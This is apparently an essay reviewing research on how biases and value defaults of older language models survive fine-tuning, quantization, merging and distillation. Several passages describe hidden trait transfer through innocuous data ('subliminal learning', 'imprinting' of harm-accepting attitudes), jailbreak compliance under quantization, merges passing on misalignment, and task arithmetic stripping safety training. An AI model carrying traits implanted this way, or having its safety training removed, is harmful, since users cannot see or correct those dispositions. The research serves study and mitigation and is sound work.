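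A model can apparently be behind the public on religion while being ahead of it on tolerance. Most countries in the sample drifted towards self-expression, and three of Daryani and colleagues' four models placed countries further along that axis than the latest survey did. On the other axis, three of the four placed countries too near the traditional end.

Liu and colleagues' findings were more reassuring. They compared answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions that appeared in all three, and the models matched the latest round best. They suggest this is because the people who rate answers during training have present-day views and because recent text is more plentiful. However, they looked only at countries whose opinions the models already matched well. The two studies' results also differ less than their conclusions do, because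 in Daryani and colleagues' data, too, every model fitted the latest survey best when distances were averaged over all countries.

Liu and colleagues' test also fits the definition of a default more closely. The other two teams asked models to describe a country's opinions, which tests knowledge. A chatbot could accurately describe Canadians' views in 1999 and still give a user advice that reflects the views of 2026.

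A more serious problem for the question of ageing is that all the surveys in these three studies ended before the models tested in the two 2026 papers came out. The gaps those papers report already existed at release, so they would belong in the formula's second term, and S would remain unknown. If the lags are real, they suggest that models are already several years behind at release.

Newer surveys could fill this gap. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates of change with surveys on 120 everyday situations in 26 societies, from 2000–2003 and 2023–2024. The later surveys came well after the release of BERT and GPT-2, but the earlier ones are too old to represent norms at the time of their release. The World Values Survey's eighth round was still unpublished when Saha and colleagues wrote. Once it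 appears, a researcher could give its questions to a checkpoint unchanged since 2023, such as Llama 2, and compare the answers with those from the seventh and eighth rounds. That would measure S almost directly for a chat model. BERT can't fill in a questionnaire, so for the old encoders researchers would have to collect new ratings of old test sentences.

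## What survives fine-tuning

Since at least 2020, researchers have tested whether fine-tuned models keep their parents' defaults, first in classifiers and later in chat models. Defaults often survive, but less reliably than the warning on BERT's model card suggests.

### A test for inheritance

A descendant inherits a default from its parent if changing the parent, but not the fine-tuning data or procedure, changes that default in the descendant. A shared default doesn't show inheritance, because the descendant could have learned it from the fine-tuning data.

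Suppose two language models differ in how often they call an unnamed doctor "he". A hospital fine-tunes some copies of both on its old records, in which most doctors are men, and others on recent notes, which mostly use "they". The figures below are invented.

| Parent | "He" before fine-tuning (%) | "He" after training on old records (%) | "He" after training on recent notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
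| Model A | 90 | 88 | 40 |
| Model B | 50 | 86 | 20 |

After training on the old records, A's child uses "he" almost exactly as often as A did, but B's child uses it nearly as often, although B didn't. The parents were 40 points apart, and their children are only 2 points apart. After training on the recent notes, A's child is quite unlike A, but the choice of parent still makes a difference of 20 points, half the original gap. Comparing only A with its children would wrongly suggest that the habit was inherited in the first case and lost in the second.

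Two parent models usually differ in size, design and training text as well as in the default under study, so a difference between their fine-tuned descendants shows only that something about the parent matters. Researchers get a clearer answer when they change only that default in a parent. Chance also affects training, for instance through the order of the examples, so they need to fine-tune each parent several times.

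### The dispute over bias transfer

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reduced a bias in the parent model. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 encoder, to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab. In one version, they penalized the model when its prediction depended heavily on the name of a group, such as "Muslim". They then replaced the layer that produced the labels and fine-tuned the model, without the penalty, on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

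The test used harmless New York Times sentences that each mention one of 25 groups. The final classifier wrongly flagged 23 per cent of them if its parent had trained without the penalty and 19 per cent if its parent had trained with it. In the other direction, from Stormfront to Gab, the rate fell from 33 to 25 per cent, but it varied a lot between runs. So part of the correction survived a second round of training that included nothing to preserve it. Using the penalty directly in the Stormfront training worked a little better, bringing the rate to 16 per cent.

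In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues planted a bias in a parent model. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and trained an image classifier on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other collections that had no yellow squares. When they added a square to a test picture, the fine-tuned model was more likely to misclassify the picture than a model whose parent was trained without the squares. A small number of marked photographs was enough, and marking more didn't consistently strengthen the effect.

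The researchers also found biases that ImageNet already contains. For example, a model trained on ImageNet associates yellow circles with tennis balls. CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, has no tennis balls. Adding yellow circles to its test pictures skewed the guesses of models that had started from ImageNet, but not those of models trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Both groups were trained on the same CIFAR-10 data, so the sensitivity came from the parent model.

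Steed and colleagues took the other side in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). They found that reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning did little to reduce it in the finished classifier, and that the fine-tuning data explained the classifier's bias better. Baksi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024). In one of their two tests, where models guessed people's occupations from online biographies, bias in the fine-tuning data accounted for most of the variation in bias among the classifiers.

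However, Baksi and colleagues also report that changing the associations in the fine-tuning data only occasionally changed a classifier's behaviour, and only when the model had no pretraining. This fits badly with their title, because correcting the data isn't enough if a pretrained model doesn't respond to changes in it.

How much of the variation a factor accounts for also depends on how much that factor varied in the experiment. Suppose classifiers keep half of their parents' bias, but the parents differ by only 4 points and the datasets by 40. The datasets will account for nearly all the variation, even though inheritance is strong. A developer choosing between an encoder from 2019 and one from 2026 might be comparing parents that differ by much more than 4 points.

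Wang and Russakovsky's *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports results between the two positions. They trained one parent model to tell men from women, which made it highly sensitive to gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each parent on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to detect one of eleven features, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference in false alarm rates between women and men.

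The gender-trained parent produced more bias than any of the other three for four of the eleven features (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven. If BERT behaves like these image models, the statement on its card that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version is wrong.

Wang and Russakovsky also removed much of the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In the original data, only 20 per cent of the people with bags under their eyes were women, and with one widely used pretrained model the gap in false alarms was 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30 per cent cut the gap to 27 points without lowering accuracy, and raising it to 40 per cent cut the gap to 5 points with a small loss of accuracy. However, a developer has to know about a bias to correct it this way.

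Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because that team froze most of the model's weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since some biases survived even when all the weights could change. In those cases, though, the new data contained nothing about the biased feature. Wang and Russakovsky's photographs always included both men and women, so fine-tuning could teach the model that gender was a poor predictor.

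### Two answers for chat models

A chat model goes through more stages of training than a classifier. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of general text, then train it on example questions and answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training often follows, using pairs of answers in which a person or program has marked one as better. People who make descendants can add more rounds of supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

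In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They did this three times for each combination and measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much to allocate for some purpose, and in some versions first asked whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. A model with the bias gives a higher figure after seeing the 74.

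Each model had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers checked which models had similar lists. On average, models with different parents were 12 per cent further apart than models with the same parent. Models fine-tuned on different instruction data were only 4 per cent further apart than models fine-tuned on the same data. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

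The parent model mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but neither mattered very much. When the team tried to recreate the published OLMo and T5 fine-tunes from the same parents and much the same data, the copies' average scores correlated with the originals' at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of that mismatch arose because the team used adapters and a reduced sample of T5's instructions to save compute, and some of it is chance.

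In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two popular datasets, either WildChat (real conversations between users and a chatbot) or Alpaca (instructions and answers written by a language model). At intervals during training, they asked the model 550 questions on eleven topics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

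Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points in the smallest Llama model, and most of the increase came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points. These shifts reflected the training data, as 72 per cent of the WildChat examples the team sampled were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

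Preference training with two common datasets changed the models' positions much less, because the better and worse answers in them mostly differ in style. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is a little too strong. In their results, one method raised support on climate questions by 27 points, a larger shift than Alpaca had produced on immigration. When they trained models on pairs of answers that took opposite sides, some methods shifted the models' positions a great deal.

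The two papers' experiments are compatible, although one paper names pretraining as the main source of a model's biases and the other names supervised fine-tuning as the main source of its values. Bhatia and colleagues studied how a given model changes when the fine-tuning data change. They didn't try to measure how much comes from pretraining, which a footnote leaves for future work. Itzhak and colleagues varied both the parent model and the fine-tuning data, so only their study compares their effects.

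They also measured different things. A model can learn how to answer questions about immigration directly from a fine-tuning dataset with many such answers, but hardly any dataset has examples of how to respond to an irrelevant figure such as 74 per cent. It makes sense that fine-tuning would change the first kind of behaviour and leave the second largely as it was in the parent model. Someone could test this fairly easily by putting the 550 questions to Itzhak and colleagues' swapped models. Most of the 32 cognitive biases are errors of reasoning rather than normative defaults, although the list does include stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

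### The same preferences on different parents

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that applies the causal test directly to values. It studies reward models, which developers make by fine-tuning a language model to score answers and then use to train chatbots. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had reward models score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model made from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one made from Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

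The study tested ten leading reward models using 54 versions of a question and lists of words that psychologists use to study values. Llama's descendants favoured words about individual achievement and Gemma's favoured words about relationships, a medium-sized effect. The study found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models, before any fine-tuning.

In a later experiment, reward models were trained from a Llama and a Gemma parent with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Because the parents differed in the same way and the data were identical, this is strong evidence of inheritance. The main limitation is that nearly all the answers were single words. The study also shows only that a value-laden default can survive fine-tuning, not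 that an outdated one can, because preferring "Freedom" to "Love" isn't outdated.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a related effect. Reward models slightly favour text written by their own parent model or its close relatives, even among models trained on the same data.

### When a fine-tune gets fine-tuned again

Many descendants are two or more generations from the root, so a default added in one round of fine-tuning may have to survive another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. They made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B by varying the mix of answers in the training data, from one that always sided with the Republicans to one that almost always sided with the Democrats. They then trained each version again on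 every mix, in steps of 10 per cent.

The results depended on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, a roughly even mix of answers from the two parties was enough to make any of the eleven models neutral. With DPO, a common form of preference training, an even mix changed the models little, and making a strongly partisan model neutral required a clear majority of answers from the other party. Some sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, couldn't make the most partisan models neutral with any mix. GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its own answers, so it has little effect on a model that always gives the same answer.

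Traces of earlier training can remain even after a model's default answers have changed. The researchers told models that now leaned Democratic to ignore their earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Among models with two rounds of training, those that had been neutral after the first round switched on 39 per cent of the questions, compared with 14 per cent for those that had already leaned Democratic and only 2 per cent for those that had leaned Republican. Testing only the models' current opinions would have missed this difference.

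The researchers had themselves trained these opinions into the models, using several paraphrases of each question. Liu and colleagues also report that changes in political opinion had no consistent effect on standard tests of social bias. A fine-tuned model that has lost its parent's political opinions may therefore still have its parent's social biases, such as stereotypes about nurses.

### What decides whether a default survives

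The most important condition seems to be whether the new data bear on the default at all. Salman and colleagues explain why with a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For each training example, the weights w change in proportion to

(y − σ(w · x)) × x

Here x is the list of features, y is the correct label (0 or 1), and σ is the function that converts the total into a probability. If a feature is zero in x, its weight doesn't change.

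Suppose a review classifier has a weight of 2 for "excellent" and −1.5 for "wheelchair", and a developer fine-tunes it on a million film reviews that never mention wheelchairs. The weight for "excellent" may change a lot, but the weight for "wheelchair" stays at −1.5. In a large network, features share weights, so training on other words will also shift the response to "wheelchair" somewhat. That shift could make the result more or less fair, since nothing in the data favours a fairer one.

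Deep networks seem to behave roughly like this. Salman and colleagues trained a model on pictures in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of dogs and cats with no people in them. The model was still much more likely to label a picture as a dog when a person was present, even if all its weights had changed. But new data can change a default without covering it exactly. When Liu and colleagues trained models on some political questions, the models' answers to other political questions shifted in the same direction, but less.

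The amount of new data matters too. Wang and Russakovsky found that about 512 photographs were enough to make the choice of parent irrelevant for recognizing earrings, while bags under the eyes took about 4,096. The parent's gender bias is more useful to the child, and lasts longer, when a feature is harder to see and correlates more closely with gender in the data. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 pairs of answers to mitigate the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, and even that many didn't close the gap between either of them and reward models made from Qwen. In another developer's pair of reward models, made with a method that preserves more of the parent, a striking difference remained after more than 630,000 pairs.

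These figures don't establish a general threshold, because a photograph labelled "earrings" isn't comparable to a pair of chatbot answers, and ten examples that bear on a default behaviour may change it more than ten thousand that don't. They do suggest that a hobbyist who fine-tunes on a few hundred examples will leave much of the parent model unchanged.

Whether a bias survives also depends on which weights the fine-tuner changes. Salman and colleagues tried to remove the yellow-square bias by scattering squares at random over the new pictures. This worked when they trained the whole network, but only partly when they trained just the last layer. Training only that layer can change how the network uses what the earlier layers detect, but those layers still detect the squares.

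Freezing the earlier layers to preserve good defaults had mixed results when Jin and colleagues tried it with the encoder in which they had reduced the bias against group names. It raised the share of harmless newspaper sentences that the Stormfront classifier wrongly flagged from 19 to 35 per cent, but lowered the Gab classifier's share from 25 to 16 per cent. They suggest that the Stormfront classifier did worse because a classifier with a frozen encoder has fewer parameters to adjust and so relies on crude cues, such as the name of a group.

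Adapters usually adjust weights throughout the network, so they are less restrictive than training only the last layer. They can change a model's values considerably. Liu and colleagues found that training on lopsided opinions made a model more lopsided than its data, whether they used an adapter or changed all the weights. But Christian and colleagues used adapters for all their own reward models, so training every weight might have closed more of the gap. None of these studies directly compares how well adapters and full fine-tuning remove a default inherited from pretraining. Loading the model without the adapter fully restores the parent's defaults.

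Finally, a fine-tuner may replace the label set. If someone turns a classifier with two gender labels into one that sorts photographs by hairstyle, the gender labels are gone, but the associations learned in earlier layers can remain because only the last layer is new. Jin and colleagues replaced that layer before every second round of training, and part of the effect of the first round survived. Similarly, models that had learned to recognise tennis balls still reacted to yellow circles after "tennis ball" was no longer one of their labels.

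Some researchers describe current safety training as shallow, so fine-tuning may remove a chatbot's refusals more easily than its associations, but none of these experiments compares the two.

### From legal documents to job applications

Suppose a law firm fine-tuned RoBERTa in 2020 to sort 20,000 documents into twelve types, such as leases, wills and court judgments. In 2026 the firm's HR department wants to screen job applications. A programmer takes the legal model, replaces the twelve labels with "interview" and "reject", and fine-tunes it on 1,500 past applications and recruiters' decisions on them. RoBERTa may have learned from its training text to associate certain jobs with men. Would that association affect applicants in 2026?

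The first fine-tuning probably did little to change how the encoder relates gender to occupation, because someone's gender rarely helps to tell a lease from a will, even though the documents mention many men and women with jobs.

An intermediate round of fine-tuning can evidently add gender bias to a model. Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how much better it did on sentences that match gender stereotypes about jobs than on sentences that contradict them. The gap was 8.0 points when they trained RoBERTa directly for this task, 10.5 when they first trained it to guess occupations from biographies, and 9.3 when they also reduced gender bias during that first step. The last two figures are too close, given the variation between runs, to prove much about the mitigation. Fine-tuning on old legal documents that call every judge "he" might likewise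 strengthen a model's association between judges and men.

The second fine-tuning is different because its data are about people and their jobs. If the recruiters' decisions were fair, training on them could make the model ignore gender, although 1,500 examples may be too few. If the recruiters favoured men for technical jobs, RoBERTa's association between gender and jobs would help the model predict their decisions, so training would tend to keep it. The firm then couldn't tell from the finished model whether the bias came from RoBERTa or from its own recruiters.

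It could find out by training several screening models from different parents, testing them on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender, and averaging the results over several runs. The table gives invented score differences, in points out of 100.

| Parent of the screening model | Trained on the recruiters' decisions | Trained on rebalanced decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal model | 9 | 3 |
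| RoBERTa, without the legal training | 9 | 3 |
| Legal model after reducing its gender bias | 6 | 2 |

With these results, the years of sorting leases made no difference. Reducing the bias in the parent lowers the gap from 9 points to 6, so at least 3 points are inherited. Rebalancing the recruiters' decisions lowers it from 9 to 3, so the firm's own data is the better place to start. Doing both would lower the gap to 2.

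This gap would be a bias present from the start rather than a result of the model's age. An applicant who writes "they/them" under their name is a better test of ageing. Suppose that line was rare in RoBERTa's training text, absent from the legal documents and present in only two or three of the past applications. The encoder's 2019 representation of it could then pass through both rounds of fine-tuning almost unchanged, like the weight for "wheelchair". Newer applications could correct this, but only if enough of them included the line and recruiters had judged those applications fairly.

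## What survives merging, quantization and distillation

Fine-tuning gives a developer the chance to add examples that reflect newer norms. Quantization and merging use no new examples. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, so the new examples come from the older model. Developers can quantize, merge or distill a model without thinking about values, but all three methods can change a model's defaults.

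### Rounding the weights

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, in which each weight can take only sixteen values (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). In one common format, each group of 64 weights has its own sixteen evenly spaced values.

If the weights in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45, the 16 levels of a 4-bit copy are 0.05 apart, and the 256 levels of an 8-bit copy are about 0.003 apart. The table shows three of these weights.

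| | Original | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.15 |
| Second weight | −0.084 | −0.085 | −0.10 |
| Third weight | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.05 |

If the model answers "yes" whenever the sum is above 0.06, the 4-bit copy changes its answer and the 8-bit copy doesn't. If the sum had been 0.5, both copies would have kept the original answer. Rounding should therefore mostly affect answers where the sum is close to the threshold.

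### Stable averages, unstable answers

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, studied 50 quantized copies of ten chat models. They put the same questions from 13 tests of social bias to each model before and after quantization. Quantization changed 10 to 20 per cent of the answers the original model had been uncertain about, compared with fewer than 2 per cent, on most tests, of those it had been confident about.

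Average scores can hide such changes. Suppose a model gives 100 biased answers out of 1,000. After quantization, 60 of those become unbiased and 60 previously unbiased answers become biased. The average is the same, but 120 answers have changed. In two of Hua and colleagues' tests, 13 to 14 per cent of answers changed without a significant change in the average. In a test with free-text conversations, the figure was 21 per cent, which may be too high because the classifier that judged free text overstated the changes on some tests.

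About 2 per cent of the bias averages changed significantly with 8-bit copies, and 9 to 13 per cent with 4-bit copies, depending on the method. These changes were as likely to be decreases in bias as increases.

Quantization can also affect bias differently for different social groups. Across the quantized copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 per cent, while those about men rose by 7 per cent. Hua and colleagues report a wider range for a single model, from a 14.1 per cent fall to an 18.6 per cent rise, but in their detailed results those two figures come from models of different sizes.

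Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found a clearer direction in one model. They used questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, so a model can only say so or guess. A bias score of 0 means its guesses don't lean towards stereotypes. The table gives results for one quantization method, AWQ, with accuracy on a general knowledge test for comparison.

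| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: bias | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-14B: bias | Qwen2.5-14B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 63.1 | 2.2 | 79.7 |
| 8-bit | 5.7 | 62.0 | 2.2 | 79.9 |
| 4-bit | 7.0 | 64.8 | 1.6 | 78.7 |
| 3-bit | 13.0 | 42.6 | 2.2 | 74.6 |

At 4 bits, Llama's bias score nearly doubled while its accuracy rose slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias. The 3-bit copy lost a third of its accuracy, so its bias may be part of a general breakdown. Qwen's bias hardly changed.

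The measured effect of quantization on bias also depends on the test. Marcuzzi and colleagues checked which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability. On this test, the same 3-bit Llama was less biased than the original, favouring the stereotyped sentence 66.7 per cent of the time, down from 73.4.

There is less evidence on the old encoders. Hua and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of 8-bit copies. Gonçalves and Strubell found that quantization reduced bias in BERT and RoBERTa, while Ramesh and colleagues got mixed results.

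Quantization can also change how often a model refuses requests, in either direction. Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 prompts designed to get round its safety training, while its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, and the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B to 24.2 per cent for its 4-bit copy. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

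Kaya then checked whether random errors as large as the real rounding errors would have the same effects. They shifted the models by up to several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The original shifts therefore came from the particular errors in a copy, and another 4-bit copy of the same model may behave differently. Neither affected model showed a shift in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format.

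Rounding may weaken or strengthen a default from 2019, but any shift toward current norms would be accidental. None of these studies compared a model's opinions on subjects such as immigration before and after quantization, so the evidence covers stereotypes and refusals better than stated values.

### Why a merge keeps its base

If A and B are the weights of two fine-tunes of the same base and a is B's share of the mix, their weighted average is

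merged = (1 − a) × A + a × B

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. If T_A and T_B are the two task vectors, then A = base + T_A and B = base + T_B. Substituting these into the first formula gives

merged = base + (1 − a) × T_A + a × T_B

The average contains the whole base because the two shares add up to 1. Only the fine-tuners' changes get diluted. A second method adds the task vectors together and multiplies them by a scale, s, which the developer chooses by testing:

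merged = base + s × (T_A + T_B)

Again the base is present in full.

The review classifier has a weight of −1.5 for "wheelchair". Suppose one developer fine-tunes it on reviews of accessible hotels, which raises the weight to 0. Another fine-tunes it on film reviews that never mention wheelchairs, and the weight stays at −1.5. An equal average of the two models has a weight of −0.75, so merging undoes half of the correction. Adding the task vectors with s = 1 would keep all of it. If neither developer had changed the weight, it would be −1.5 in every merge.

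Averaging more models brings the result closer to the base. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular. If ten perpendicular vectors each have a length of 1, their average has a length of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The merged model is then less than a third as far from the base as each parent. Distance is only a rough guide to behaviour, but such a merge seems to partly return the model to its base.

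Merging a chat model with its own base has a similar effect on safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that, for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base's share grew, then levelled off at about the base model's score. The paper argues that any such merge must be at least as safe as the base, which is already public. The results are consistent with that but don't prove it, since a model with weights halfway between two others need not behave halfway between them.

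A merge can also take on one parent's faults. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with useful skills. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small set of safety failures in simple merges, whose answers drift from those of the parent with the strongest safety training. Neither paper is about outdated norms. Going by the arithmetic of merging, a default shared by all the parents should usually survive, but a correction made in only one of them may not.

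Developers can use the same arithmetic to remove a default on purpose. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic texts in a thousand samples fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little loss of fluency. They counted toxic texts with Detoxify, and classifiers of that kind tend to flag the names of groups as insults, so part of the drop could be due to the edited model mentioning such groups less often.

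Subtraction also requires someone to know about a default and collect examples of it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that removing bias aggressively this way often makes a model less fluent, and that people can use the same method to strip out safety training.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, the existing model is the teacher and the new one is the student. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. With probabilities, training commonly tries to minimise

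loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and Σ means the sum over all words. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Suppose an old teacher model continues "The doctor said that" with "he" 80 per cent of the time, "she" 15 per cent and "they" 5 per cent. A student model with the same probabilities has a cross-entropy loss of 0.61. A student that uses "he" 40 per cent of the time, "she" 20 per cent and "they" 40 per cent has a loss of 1.02, so training pushes it towards the older usage.

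A distilled student model may contain none of its teacher's weights. Its base_model tag, if it has one, will usually name the model that supplied its starting weights. A developer can start from a 2026 model, train it on text generated by a 2023 model and correctly declare only the newer one as its base.

Students don't copy everything, however. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can perform well and still make substantially different predictions from its teacher. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), teachers had learned to rely less on misleading cues in their data, but their students didn't reliably inherit this, and some ended up more biased than their teachers. For BERT and RoBERTa, by contrast, Marcuzzi and colleagues cite Gonçalves and Strubell's finding that distillation reduced social bias but also lowered performance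 somewhat.

### Preferences passed through numbers

In the doctor example, the old habit is visible in the teacher's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
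2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student, made from the same base as the teacher, on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues got such results reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but with open-weight models they found the effect for only four animals.

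Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and they consider it fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 12.9 per cent, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent.

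Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this account by tuning the training speed separately for each adapter size. The smallest adapters passed on the preference best. With about 25,800 lists of numbers, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also pass on the preference, but it took far more data.

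*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without adapters when researchers steer the teacher's internal activations instead of giving it an instruction. Calling the effect an artifact of adapters is therefore too strong, but adapters make it much easier to produce, and many people who fine-tune models use them to save money.

A shared base helps transfer a great deal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns to shift its internal activations in a direction that imitates the teacher's instruction. The same direction would probably mean something else in a model with a different internal layout. But a shared base isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights, and Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer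 between different bases.

A teacher model can pass its preferences to a student more easily by answering ordinary instructions than by listing numbers. Conmy (2026) and Casademunt and colleagues (2026) attribute this to faint traces of the preference that survive filtering, which fits Feng and colleagues' own results. Related preferences may also spread. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with one preference came to favour similar things too.

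Subliminal learning needs the teacher and student to share a base model, which limits how much it can add to the worry about ageing values. A student made from the same base as its teacher already has that base's defaults, so the number lists could only add traits from the teacher's later training or instructions. Old defaults would spread further if they passed to students from other model families, but the evidence from number lists is weakest for those students.

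### Attitudes passed through science answers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested transfer between model families with more ordinary training data. Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. They had both versions answer the same science and technical questions, then used only the correct answers to train student models with different bases. The training text contained no harmful requests or refusals.

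They tested the students on scenarios in which a model must choose between an operational goal and avoiding harm to people. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0 per cent after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5 and 28.1 per cent. The teachers scored 56.3 and 24.9 per cent, so most of the difference between the teachers carried over to the students.

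Much of the transfer depended on the about 2 per cent of words and word fragments where the two teachers would have continued the same text differently. Leaving these out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect.

This is better evidence for inheritance by distillation than the experiments with cats, because the students had different bases and learned from a realistic kind of data. However, transfer was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite students hardly differed. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests also didn't consistently follow their teachers'. Tang and Yen had trained the attitudes into the teachers to make them clearly different. An old model's habit of calling doctors "he" may pass on more easily, since it appears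 openly in the text, but they didn't test anything like it.

### Fidelity and visibility

| Route | What tends to happen to defaults | What reveals the descent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Averages usually change little, but close calls flip, especially at 4 bits or fewer | The base_model tag, or weights that match after rounding |
| Merging | Defaults common to all parents probably survive, but one parent's correction may shrink | Tags for several parents, or weights close to the shared base |
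| Distillation | Some defaults pass on, some weaken and some grow stronger | Often only the developer's own account |

Of the three methods, quantization is usually the most faithful to the original model and the easiest to trace. A tester can put the same questions to the copy and the original, as Hua and colleagues did, and see which answers changed. For a merge, the tester needs every parent model, and a missing tag can make the parents hard to find, though the weights should still identify the family.

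Someone testing a distilled model may not know that there is an older model to compare it with. If a student model made in 2026 shows an attitude from 2023, the cause could be its teacher, its own base model or old text in its training data. The student's tags and weights can identify only the base. To separate the causes, someone would have to train the same base again on another teacher's answers to the same questions, which requires the developer's data and training settings.

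## Who corrects an old model, and whether the correction spreads

The third premise of the worry about ageing values is that nobody corrects outdated defaults, in the old models or in their descendants. Researchers have counted how often publishers edit their models and how often software developers replace them, but hardly anyone seems to have studied updates made because norms had changed. The counts can still show whether a correction would reach users.

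### What maintaining a model would involve

An outdated default goes out of use only if people do four things:

1. notice it
2. change the model, usually by relabelling data and training again
3. publish the new weights where users will find them
4. switch from the old weights to the new ones

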